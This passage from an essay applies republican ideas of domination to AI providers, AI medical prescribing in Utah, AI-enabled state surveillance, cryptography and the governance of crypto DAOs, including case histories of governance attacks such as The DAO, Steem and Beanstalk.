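The other difficulty is that if everyone is always under domination, the word no longer identifies an injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination". Hamilton's argument faces this problem in the case of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements don't give away the surprise. The man has changed his behavior because of an algorithm, but the change took only a click, and he passes the eyeball test because he has no reason to fear or defer to anybody.

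### Can the people be a master too?

Simpson thinks the problem is deeper, and that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines three masters, none of them strong enough to interfere with a slave alone, though any two could do it together. If one wants to interfere and the other two refuse, the slave depends on both of them continuing to refuse. If all three are kind, two would have to change their minds instead of one, but the slave still has reason to stay in their favor.

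Simpson's real-life example is a Dalit, a member of the group once called untouchable, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. If all the villagers sincerely gave up caste prejudice, only their convictions would protect him from a mob, and Pettit has always insisted that another person's goodwill is not enough to make someone free.

In Pettit's account, citizens escape imperium, or domination by the state, only if they can resist their government, in the last resort by revolution. They have this power even before they organize, because they could join forces if they had to. But they could also join forces against any one of their neighbors. If this potential power counts, the people dominate every individual. If it doesn't, the people have no hold on the state, which then dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's civic virtue.

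In his 2026 reply, Pettit contrasts a town council, which can make a new plan for whatever comes up, with a team of lifeguards, which has ready plans for a few emergencies. Citizens who vote, sue and protest under a constitution are more like the lifeguards, because they have plans for checking the government but none for persecuting a neighbor. Similarly, drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no plan for jointly attacking cyclists. A mob could form, and that is worth worrying about if it's likely, but the possibility doesn't mean that a group able to attack at will already exists.

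The reply works well for strangers in a peaceful town, but less well where people know without being told that others will join in. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts a professor facing bored students with a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the bathroom. The students could throw the professor out, but none of them expects the rest to help. The diners and staff can count on one another to throw the man out, which makes them what the philosopher Frank Lovett calls a latent team. Pettit accepts that such groups dominate. The villagers at the well could be a latent team or a harmless crowd, depending on what they expect of one another. Those expectations can change quickly, so Simpson's worry doesn't go away entirely.

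Unlike a crowd that might never form, a company already has executives, a procedure for making decisions and the ability to shut off any customer's account. It can therefore dominate people whichever of the two philosophers is right. Simpson allows goodwill to count, but this doesn't help a company with a good record. He relies on goodwill against a danger that no institution can remove, whereas courts and regulators can remove much of a company's power over its customers.

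Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), rejects domination as the central complaint. He thinks people really mind inferiority, or having another person rank above them. On his view, it makes no sense to call someone inferior to a corporation, though she may be inferior to the individuals who decide what it does. He also thinks inequalities of power matter less if they are brief, narrow or easy to escape. Kolodny accuses republicans of objecting to mere possibilities and so finding masters everywhere. Pettit's reply is similar to his reply to Simpson.

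Pettit also objects to Kolodny's alternative. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted that power, he would no longer subordinate her, even though the law hadn't changed. By the same reasoning, an AI executive who sincerely disliked having so much power would not subordinate users, yet they would still have reason to want protection that doesn't depend on the executive's regret. Kolodny still seems right that it matters a lot whether power is narrow and easy to escape, and libertarians' best reply builds on this point.

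### Is a company easier to leave than a country?

A state is usually much harder to leave than an AI company, whose chatbot a user can cancel the same day. The United Nations estimated that 304 million people, fewer than 4 percent of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. Plenty of the others are happy where they are, but many couldn't leave if they tried, and anyone who does leave ends up under another state.

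| Leaving | Who has to agree? | What stays behind? | Can people do without any? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A country | Another country | Home, job, often family and language | No |
| An employer | A new employer | Pay, colleagues, sometimes health insurance | Few can |
| A social media platform | Nobody | Audience and contacts | Yes, with less political voice |
| An AI provider | Nobody, for a personal account | Records, settings, connected tools | Most still can |

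Pettit accepts part of this argument. In "Freedom in the Market" (2006) he wrote that "far from threatening republican freedom, the market can reduce dependency and domination". His reason was that nobody in a well-functioning labor market would depend on any particular master. Smith had similarly observed in 1776 that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is somewhat obliged to them all but not at the mercy of any one of them.

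Anderson's critics make the same point about jobs, objecting that workers can just quit. The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’* lists this among the main objections to her work. Anderson thinks that exit is a real option for only a small minority, according to *Talking About Private Government*, a review of that debate. An essay in American Affairs summarizes her view as being that workers who do leave mostly find other dictatorships competing for them. Nineteenth-century labor reformers had already complained that workers could leave any particular boss but still had to work for another.

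How far this applies to AI depends on the service. Aytac argues that people can't realistically quit the big social platforms, because they would lose their audience. That is less true of a chatbot, which works just as well if your friends use a different one. Hamilton adds that leaving may not help, because data collection is built into email and other basic tools that people need for work, and because someone who quits a platform is still governed by politicians its users helped elect. Like the villagers next to Próspera, people can be affected by a service they never joined.

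The option to switch providers limits a provider's power over a user but doesn't remove it. Let *s* be the money and time she needs to switch, and let *d* be what she loses because the next-best service is worse. If her provider imposes a burden *b*, she is better off leaving when *b* is greater than *s* + *d*. The provider can therefore impose any burden up to *s* + *d* without giving her reason to leave. It can also impose the full loss of *s* + *d* by closing her account. By the eyeball test, the option to switch removes domination if *s* + *d* is so small that she has no reason to be afraid.

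The ceiling holds only under certain conditions:

- **She can see the burden.** Nobody leaves over slanted advice that they haven't noticed, and Pettit counts misrepresentation as interference.
- **The rivals are independent.** Three providers that share a blacklist, or rent from one cloud company that can shut them all off, are closer to one provider.
- **She can take her records with her,** even if the provider closes the account first.
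- **The choice is hers.** An employer's freedom to switch providers doesn't help an employee whom the provider has banned.

### One bookkeeper, three providers

An imaginary bookkeeper pays $20 a month for an AI assistant, and two other companies sell one that is just as good. Her files are on her own laptop, and switching would take her an hour, which she values at $50. Her provider can therefore make her only about $50 worse off before she would do better to leave. If it bans her unfairly, she loses the hour it takes to switch. Libertarians and republicans can agree that the provider is not her master.

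Two years later the same provider stores her notes and correspondence for forty clients. Its agents pay bills and file returns for those clients, using permissions she set up one by one. The accounting firm where she works three days a week has rebuilt its systems around the provider, and all its staff need an account in good standing. The two rivals are still just as good, but rebuilding her records and agents with either one would take 100 hours, or $5,000 of her time. If the provider banned her, she would also lose her job at the firm, which pays $30,000 a year.

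The provider's terms are the same as before, and its support staff are just as polite. But when it raises the price to $60 a month, she pays the extra $480 a year without complaint, because leaving would cost ten times as much. She also thinks twice before criticizing the company online under her own name. Nobody has threatened her, and probably nobody would, but she has good reason to be careful.

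A tool for exporting her records and permissions would reduce the $5,000, but it wouldn't help with the job, because her employer decides which system the firm uses. For that, she needs someone who can reverse a wrongful ban and make the provider obey. A weaker state might tax her less, but its courts might also be less able to get her account back. A private arbitrator could do it instead, as long as someone could make the provider comply.

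## In what ways does AI let people do without the state, and on whom do they then depend?

AI can replace some of what people now get from the state, or from doctors and other professionals the state licenses. People who use it this way depend less on officials and more on whoever can switch the tool off, which may be a developer, a payment company or, quite often, still the state.

### Advice without a license

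A doctor supplies both medical knowledge and a legally recognized signature. A chatbot can offer anyone the knowledge, but a pharmacist won't dispense blood-pressure pills on its recommendation.

Even a chatbot's medical knowledge doesn't always reach the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when tested on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, which was worse than the control group.

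The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain bleed, and one got advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. These models date from 2024, so the size of the gap is probably out of date, but a better model can only make up for missing information if it responds with follow-up questions.

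Newer models still make serious mistakes. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test on 100 clinical cases. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave advice that could cause severe harm 8.9 percent of the time, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, 24.5 percent. Klaus and MacCarthy find this alarming, but an earlier version of the same study found that the best models gave safer advice than generalist physicians did, and many people who ask a chatbot have no physician to ask.

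A developer could at any time make its hosted model refuse medical questions from every user. Governments can also restrict how AI is used. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000.

### Utah lets AI sign

Utah has let AI sign prescription renewals as well. A 2024 law created an office that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI products, and a company called Doctronic has renewed prescriptions under such a waiver since January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post by Azra Bihorac, describes how a patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4.

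In October Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only among preapproved creams and other topical treatments for adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, physicians check prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and after that they check a weekly sample.

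Utah kept the power to stop the Doctronic pilot. Its contract with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets either the AI office or Doctronic end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension. Officials refused because physicians were still reviewing every refill, and added that the office had "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board's head, Alan Smith, complained in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that he and his colleagues had learned of the program from the news.

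So the doctors, not the state, lost control here. Utah can dismiss Doctronic with a notice, but it can take away a physician's license only after a formal process.

Patients are in a weaker position. Bihorac cites researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who say Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. The state's contract preserves patients' legal remedies and gives them somewhere to complain, but Doctronic's terms may make those remedies hard to use. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, objected in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that there were no plans for an independent evaluation.

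The results so far are modest, with the AI completing fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests patients made from January through September. Doctronic says that its AI agreed with doctors 97 percent of the time and that no patient came to harm. The state is now checking these claims with ten volunteer clinicians. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds.

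The federal government could also end the experiment. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own laws, and that federal law may treat such a system as a medical device that needs approval. For now, the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah has let another company, Legion Health, renew prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. Mello warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that one approved use of AI in medicine quickly leads to many more.

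### Judges, censors and payments

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a private nonprofit, began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. The software drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator revises and signs it. This could spare a builder and a customer months of waiting for a decision about a cracked foundation. But if the loser won't pay, the winner has to ask a court to enforce the decision, because the association has no guards to send, unlike the private protection agencies Nozick imagined. A private body can enforce its own rulings only if it already holds the money or controls the account, in which case both sides depend on it.

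People can also use AI to learn what their government would rather they didn't know. Someone in Shanghai who wants to ask ChatGPT about the Tiananmen Square killings faces two barriers, because the Chinese government blocks the service and OpenAI doesn't offer it in China. Open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, loosen both controls. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a model that avoided such questions. Within weeks, the American company Perplexity had retrained it to answer them and published the result. A downloaded copy works even during an internet blackout like the one Iran imposed in June 2025, but it can't provide current news.

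Payments are harder to free from gatekeepers. In May 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets a software agent pay a website directly, usually in stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for dollars. An agent in Kenya could buy a few cents' worth of data in Germany without a bank account. But Circle, which issues one of the main stablecoins, can freeze its tokens at any address, and it froze some in 2022 after the US Treasury sanctioned a crypto service. The seller may also turn the agent away. Amazon, for example, sued Perplexity in November 2025 to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon's store.

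### The same tools in officials' hands

A shortage of labor has always limited surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of roughly 16 million, and employees had to listen to the recordings themselves.

Suppose a government wants to read everything that a million people write, at 1,000 words each per day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the job takes about 8,300 readers. A language model would process the same billion words as about 1.3 billion tokens, or word fragments. At ten cents per million tokens, which small models already cost in 2025, the bill is $130 a day. Reading is then no longer the expensive part, though the model will make mistakes and the police still have to make the arrests.

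Governments can also use AI to monitor what people say. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department was using AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. The same month, TechCrunch described a leaked dataset, apparently Chinese, with 133,000 examples of posts for a language model to flag, including complaints about corrupt police. A language model may catch a bitter joke that contains none of the words a keyword filter looks for.

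Tax offices are also short of staff. In a trial, French officials used AI to search aerial photographs and had found about 20,000 undeclared swimming pools by 2022, worth about €10 million in tax. Britain's tax authority confirmed in August 2025 that its criminal investigations use AI to search social media, where holiday photographs can contradict a tax return.

AI probably helps individuals most with things they can do by themselves once they know how, such as understanding a diagnosis. It helps a state most where the state already has the records but lacks the staff to process them, as with income tax. This counts against the prediction in *The Sovereign Individual* that information technology would make income harder to tax.

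### Hammond's case that slow governments lose

In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of posts on the blog Second Best, the economist Samuel Hammond argues that AI will, on balance, weaken liberal governments if they are slow to adapt.

His argument starts from transaction costs, meaning the time, money and effort it takes to find people to deal with, bargain with them and check that they keep their word. Governments took on many jobs because citizens couldn't easily do these things themselves. AI makes them easy, and companies adopt it faster than public agencies do. Constitutional rights also stop a government from monitoring people in ways that a landlord or employer may. So people move to private schools, private security and private arbitration. Governments that don't adapt either fragment or shrink to a few core functions.

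Hammond doesn't welcome this, because he thinks individual rights depend on a capable, limited state. He wants governments to adopt AI before it makes them irrelevant. But he sees an advantage of private airports in the fact that companies "aren't obligated to respect your rights in the same way as governments", which civic republicans would consider a drawback.

His main example, in a later post on Second Best, is Uber. Taxis' share of taxi and ride-hailing trips in New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and Hammond concludes that governance shifted from a public commission to competing platforms. But the same commission licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set minimum pay for their drivers. Taxi owners lost their privileges, and the commission ended up regulating a larger industry.

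Hammond also made dated forecasts, and most of them aren't due yet:

- **Taxes.** He expected revenue to fall and audits to collapse between 2032 and 2035, as AI accountants made everyone's affairs more complicated. US federal revenue rose from about $4.9 trillion to $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025. The tax agency did lose about a quarter of its staff in early 2025, but the administration wanted those cuts. If audits collapse, AI may not be the cause.
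- **Courts.** He expected AI-assisted lawsuits to swamp the courts in the same years and push disputes into arbitration. The first half is plausible. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has cataloged hundreds of cases involving material that an AI invented, many of them brought by people without lawyers. So far, though, these people are using the state's courts more, not leaving them.
- **Medicine.** He expected the licensed professions to give way to AI in the same period. Utah began about six years early, but by a waiver that it can cancel.

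Hammond's premise that constitutional limits do much to restrain government monitoring looks weak, because agencies can buy the data companies collect. A US intelligence report declassified in 2023 confirmed that they do. Hammond also cites some of the best evidence against his own conclusion. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the spread of railroads and telegraphs across the United States from 1817 to 1905, and found that the federal bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to check on distant officials. Hammond accepts that AI could do the same for strong states, and even give them a monopoly on the technology.

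His forecast that governments would come to rely on private contractors has proved more accurate. Indonesia, for example, runs its immigration service on Amazon's cloud. A state that does this can watch and tax people more closely than ever and still have less control over its own administrative systems.

### What cryptography protects

Most tools for escaping a government's reach, from May's untraceable networks to bitcoin, rely on public-key cryptography. Each user has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may see. In bitcoin's version, the public key is *K* = *kG*. The private key *k* is a number of up to 256 binary digits, *G* is a fixed point on a curve, and *kG* means *G* added to itself *k* times by a special rule. A laptop can compute *K* from *k* in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling. The best published method for recovering *k* from *K* on ordinary computers takes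 roughly 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which is far too many to be feasible.

The owner of *k* can sign a payment, and anyone can verify the signature using *K*. Related mathematics lets two strangers agree on a secret over a line that the police are tapping, which protects private messages and connections to blocked websites. But nobody has proved that computing *k* from *K* has to be hard. People rely on its being hard because decades of public attempts to do it have failed.

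On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had turned up mathematical weaknesses in certain encryption methods that internet security relies on. Each company made its discovery independently of the other. The models didn't create these weaknesses, which are as old as the methods themselves. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, years ahead of plan.

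People who rely on older tools therefore know that something is wrong but not whether it affects them. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies didn't say whether the kind of mathematics bitcoin uses is affected. If it is, and a practical attack exists, someone could work out an owner's private key and spend the coins, and no bank could reverse the payment. Official notices on December 2 didn't settle the matter either. Three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information.

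There is a good case for secrecy, since publishing the methods would make them available to every thief and police state. But the US government also breaks codes, through the NSA, and it learned of the weaknesses before anyone who uses encryption to hide from it. New cryptography won't protect old messages either, because a government that recorded encrypted traffic years ago can keep it until it can decrypt it.

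Exit is still possible. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and which anyone may adopt. The messaging app Signal had already added post-quantum protection in 2023. But people who want to escape the state's reach are now relying on standards from NIST, a US federal agency, and on two AI companies' word that those standards are sound, though outside cryptographers can keep testing them.

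### One invoice, two computers

An illustrator in Lisbon has drawn a book cover for a publisher in Toronto. She wants an AI agent to read the contract, write a matching $400 invoice, email it and record the payment. She could use a hosted agent or an open-weight model on her own laptop.

| Layer | Who can stop the hosted agent? | Who can stop the local model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The developer, by changing or retiring it | Nobody can recall her copy |
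| Account | The provider, by closing it | She doesn't need one |
| Chips | The data center's owner | Only someone who takes her laptop |
| Records | The provider, by locking her out | Only someone who takes or breaks into her laptop |
| Email and internet | Her email and internet companies | The same companies |
| Payment | Her bank or a payment company | The same companies |

Running the model herself is practical. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. It would probably be less capable than the best hosted models, so it might misread a clause about late fees. She would also have to install it, keep it secure and notice its mistakes herself.

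In return, she no longer depends on the provider. Her records are also harder to inspect secretly. The police could order a provider to hand over its copy without her knowledge, but if the only copy is on her laptop, they would have to search the laptop.

The two versions are the same from the email onward. Her bank can refuse the transfer, and it reports to the tax office no matter which model wrote the invoice. If the publisher in Toronto won't pay, she will need a court.

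## What happened when crypto tried to govern without the state?

Crypto is the largest experiment so far in doing without courts, banks and officials. Its builders took up the cypherpunks' hope that code could do much of the state's work, and they now have about a decade of results. Crypto runs on blockchains, which are ledgers copied across thousands of computers so that no single owner can quietly alter them. Smart contracts are programs stored on the ledger that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules.

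In a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, smart contracts hold the funds and apply the rules. Members change the rules by voting, usually with one vote per token. ForkLog's *‘Good’ or ‘nothing’?* (2026) reports more than 12,000 DAOs managing roughly $28 billion in total.

### How a token vote works

1. Someone submits a proposal, often with the code that will carry it out. Many DAOs accept proposals only from people who hold, or have the backing of, a minimum number of tokens.
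2. The DAO counts each holder's tokens. A careful DAO uses a snapshot, meaning the balances at some moment before voting began.
3. Holders vote for several days, or delegate their votes to someone else while keeping the tokens.
4. The proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against, and enough votes to meet a minimum called the quorum.
5. After a delay, which gives opponents time to react, the smart contract carries out the decision. In some DAOs the vote is only a poll, and it takes effect only if the few people who hold the contract's keys act on it.

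Anyone can buy the tokens, and people with more money at stake get more say, as the designers intended. But holders can also sell their votes, lend them or leave them with a custodian, which citizens can't do with their votes.

### The DAO, 2016

The first famous DAO was an investment fund called The DAO. It ran on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. In May 2016, more than 11,000 people invested ether worth about $150 million. Under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in words.

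The code had a bug. When an investor withdrew money, the contract sent it before reducing the investor's balance. On June 17 an attacker used a program to withdraw repeatedly before the contract updated the balance, and took 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. Another rule in the contract locked the stolen ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to respond.

They proposed a fork, a new version of the software that would move the ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal poll that weighted votes by ether held, about 87 percent favored the fork, but the voters held only around 5 percent of all ether. Most of Ethereum's users switched on July 20. A minority thought the ledger should never be changed to undo a theft and carried on with the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

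Investors got their money back without a court. But by The DAO's own terms, the attacker had arguably done nothing wrong. A loose group of developers, exchanges and miners (the operators whose computers added new entries to the ledger) decided otherwise, though no rule had given them the authority to do so.

### Steem, 2020

Steem was a blockchain for blogging. Holders of its token, STEEM, elected twenty "witnesses", who ran it and could change its software. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain, bought Steemit, the company behind the main website. The purchase included about a fifth of all STEEM, which the company had promised not to vote with. The witnesses didn't trust Sun to keep that promise, so they froze those tokens.

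On March 2 three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, voted for Sun's candidates with STEEM that their customers had deposited for trading. Within hours those candidates had replaced all twenty witnesses. Voting required the exchanges to lock the tokens for up to 13 weeks, so some customers couldn't withdraw them. Binance's chief executive said he had thought the vote was for a routine upgrade, and withdrew Binance's votes.

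Sun's opponents then copied the ledger, left out the tokens he had bought, and on March 20 launched the copy as a new blockchain called Hive. In May Steem's new witnesses seized about $5 million of STEEM from 64 accounts, including those of people who had opposed Sun. Both sides had now used their control of the witnesses to take or freeze other people's property, and the owners had nobody independent to appeal to.

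### Beanstalk, 2022

Beanstalk issued a dollar stablecoin. Its voting system didn't use a snapshot of earlier holdings, so people could vote with tokens they had deposited a second earlier. It also had an emergency rule that let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal one day after somebody submitted it.

The attacker exploited both with a flash loan. The borrower takes and repays a flash loan within a single transaction, which is void if the repayment fails, so the lender can lend a stranger any amount without collateral. On April 16, 2022, the attacker submitted two proposals, one of them to donate money to Ukraine. The next day, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it to get more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposals, emptied the contract and repaid the loan.

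Beanstalk lost about $182 million without anyone forging a vote or stealing a key. The attacker kept less than half of that amount, partly because Beanstalk's own coin collapsed.

### Jupiter and Scroll

In other DAOs, the founders took power back. Jupiter, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, held over $2.3 billion in deposits in June 2025. Members had complained that the team used its large share of tokens to sway votes, according to The Defiant's *Jupiter DAO Pauses Voting After Backlash Over Team's Voting Power*. The team responded by suspending all votes until 2026. DL News' *Solana exchange Jupiter pauses DAO voting amid ‘breakdown in trust’* called this unusual, because other teams had met such complaints by giving members more control. Jupiter's *Jup DAO FAQ [June 2025 Edition]* (2025) explained that redesigning the DAO would be much harder while votes continued.

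Voting resumed, though members had learned that the team could stop it. In February 2026, about 75 percent of more than 480 million votes backed a plan to stop issuing new tokens, according to The Defiant's *Jupiter Cuts Token Emissions to Zero*.

Scroll, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, went further in September 2025, when it announced that its DAO would report to the Scroll Foundation. The foundation would keep a veto, because "DAO processes naturally move slower than the commercial speed of the market". One delegate asked what the change was, since the foundation's staff already had to approve and post every proposal.

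In April 2026 Scroll planned to dissolve its Security Council, which controlled the network's software, and hand control to a new account run by a few keyholders. *Scroll Moves to Cut Security Council and Trim DAO as Struggles Mount* (yyctrader, 2026) reports that the team justified this by the council's cost. The week before, the team had briefly raised a fee setting 1,280-fold, and users had overpaid by more than $50,000. But Scroll's users could leave. Its largest app had announced a move to a competitor in February, and by April deposits had fallen 96 percent from their 2024 peak, to $24 million.

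Jupiter and Scroll aren't unusual. Most blockchain projects promised decentralization but few delivered it, according to *How to Exit to Community*, a guide that Merk, De Filippi and colleagues based on 14 attempts to hand over control.

### Who actually holds the votes?

In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (April 2026), Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues looked for the causes of this centralization. They read the contracts of 48 active Ethereum DAOs with large treasuries and recorded who held the tokens on September 1, 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest voters had more than half of the voting power. Three mechanisms that DAOs had adopted for good reasons contributed to this concentration.

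Some DAOs require token holders to register before they vote, which helps keep a DAO's own unsold tokens out of the count. In the 36 DAOs that require it, only 21 percent of eligible tokens on average are registered. Exchanges hold many of the rest and mostly don't vote with them. In 2022 the exchange Binance did register to vote in Uniswap, a large trading service, but users protested and it withdrew, calling the registration a mistake. Lido, another DAO, doesn't require registration, and Pahari and colleagues find that Binance holds enough Lido tokens to decide any vote.

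Staking requires voters to lock up their tokens for between a week and four years. This stops people from buying tokens, voting and immediately selling them. An earlier study found this tactic in 10 of the 28 attacks it examined, but it occurred in none of the DAOs here that use staking. Most people don't want to lock up money for four years, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, gives the owner a tradable receipt and keeps the vote. Two such intermediaries, Convex and Aura, have 53 percent of the votes in Curve and 65 percent in Balancer, respectively.

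Delegation, which lets busy people pass their votes to someone better informed, had a weaker effect. In a fifth of the DAOs, the top ten delegates held over 5 percentage points more of the vote than the top ten direct voters, but in about 40 percent of DAOs with delegation there was hardly any difference. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) attributes the concentration to a popular website that lists the delegates with the most votes first. It also reports that delegates often don't share the priorities of the people who chose them, though the study could confidently match only 445 of 86,445 listed delegates to forum accounts.

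In March 2026, the European Central Bank published *Who to regulate?*, a study that tried to identify the voters in four DAOs. Born, Gati and colleagues traced the 100 largest holders and up to 20 top voters in each DAO, using data from late 2022 and May 2023. They searched forums, social media and code repositories by hand.

| DAO | What it runs | Addresses holding tokens, May 2023 | Top 5 hold | Top 100 hold |
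| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aave | Lending | 160,973 | 48% | 83% |
| Ampleforth | A currency with adjustable supply | 26,271 | 59% | 93% |
| MakerDAO | Lending and a stablecoin | 94,766 | 38% | 84% |
| Uniswap | Trading | 369,611 | 46% | 85% |

These figures make ownership look more concentrated than it is, because an address doesn't always represent one person. Addresses belonging to Uniswap itself held 43 percent of its tokens, and an exchange's address may hold the tokens of thousands of customers. The voting figures are better evidence of concentrated power. Eighteen voters controlled about half of the votes that Uniswap's holders had delegated, with tokens amounting to only 14 percent of the supply. The most active was a16z, a venture capital firm. The researchers could not identify 37 percent of the top voters in the first period or 46 percent in the second, so a user with a grievance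 often can't find out whom to complain about.

In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, Han, Lee and Li (2026) examined whether concentrated voting does harm, using data on 570 DAOs from July 2020 to September 2024. On average, the top three voters cast 67.6 percent of the votes, and half the time no more than 28 people voted. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the voters' shares, so that a single voter gives 1 and many small voters give nearly 0. They compared this measure with the growth of users' deposits in the following week.

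More concentrated DAOs grew more slowly. The paper reports that an increase of one standard deviation in concentration goes with 3.9 percentage points less growth per week, but that figure leaves out the squared term in the paper's equation. Including it reduces the effect at average concentration to about 2 points, which is still large for DAOs whose deposits shrank by 0.9 percent in an average week. This is a correlation, however, and struggling DAOs may become more concentrated because they lose their small voters. DAOs with staking grew 5.6 to 7.2 points faster, which fits the paper's theory that large holders behave better when they can't sell immediately.

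### What does it cost to capture a DAO?

An attacker who wants to pass a proposal needs enough votes to meet the quorum and to beat the opposition. The cost of control is therefore roughly

*C* = *p* × max(*Q*, *V*),

where *p* is the price of a token, *Q* is the quorum and *V* is the number of votes against. If *C* is less than what the attacker can take from the treasury, the attack pays.

Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens worth $0.50 each, a quorum of 4 million votes and a treasury of $20 million. Holders of about 6 million tokens usually vote against a bad proposal. To pass a proposal that hands over the treasury, an attacker needs just over 6 million tokens, which cost about $3 million, leaving a profit of about $17 million. Buying that many would push up the price, but even at three times the price the attacker would make about $11 million. At $0.50 a token, the attack would lose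 money only if more than 40 percent of all tokens were voted against it, and few DAOs get such a turnout.

Borrowing is much cheaper. If a lender charges 1 percent for the voting period, borrowing the same 6 million tokens costs $30,000. Borrowers also have to return only the tokens, so they don't bear the loss if the attack makes the tokens worthless. Beanstalk's attacker borrowed dollars instead, and at the lender's usual fee of 0.09 percent, borrowing $1 billion cost about $900,000.

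The more of a DAO's tokens someone already owns, the fewer they need to buy to take control and loot it, but the more they lose when looting lowers the tokens' value. In Han, Lee and Li's model, the danger is therefore greatest when someone owns a medium-sized share, enough to make control cheap but not enough to make looting cost them heavily.

Buying control of a crypto project's votes can cost very little. In August 2026 an attacker bought control of votes at Term Labs, a lending service, for about $951 and took roughly $8.5 million, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026). In October, Abracadabra, a project that once held over $6 billion, cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million so that a vote to close it down could pass. The new quorum was worth only about $26,000, according to Harrison's *Abracadabra breaks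 its DAO to shut down protocol* (2026).

A snapshot defeats flash loans, and a long delay lets users withdraw their money before a bad decision takes effect, but only if somebody notices in time. In August 2026, Binance said its security team had helped stop a proposal aimed at a $1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours to go (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). Many DAOs also let a small council veto proposals, which works against thieves but also gives the council power over everybody else.

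### How states reached systems without an office

A DAO has no headquarters to raid, and some founders counted on this. The founders of bZx, a trading service, handed it to a DAO in 2021, and one of them told members that the change would help protect it from regulators. In September 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the organization, by then called Ooki DAO, for offering illegal trading. The agency served the lawsuit through the help chat on Ooki's website and a post in its forum, and a federal judge accepted this. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the court fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down.

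The commission treated everyone who had voted with Ooki's tokens as a member of an unincorporated association. Members of such an association can be personally liable for its debts, so voting became a legal risk. Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah have passed laws that give registered DAOs limited liability, so members who want protection from lawsuits now have a reason to register with a state.

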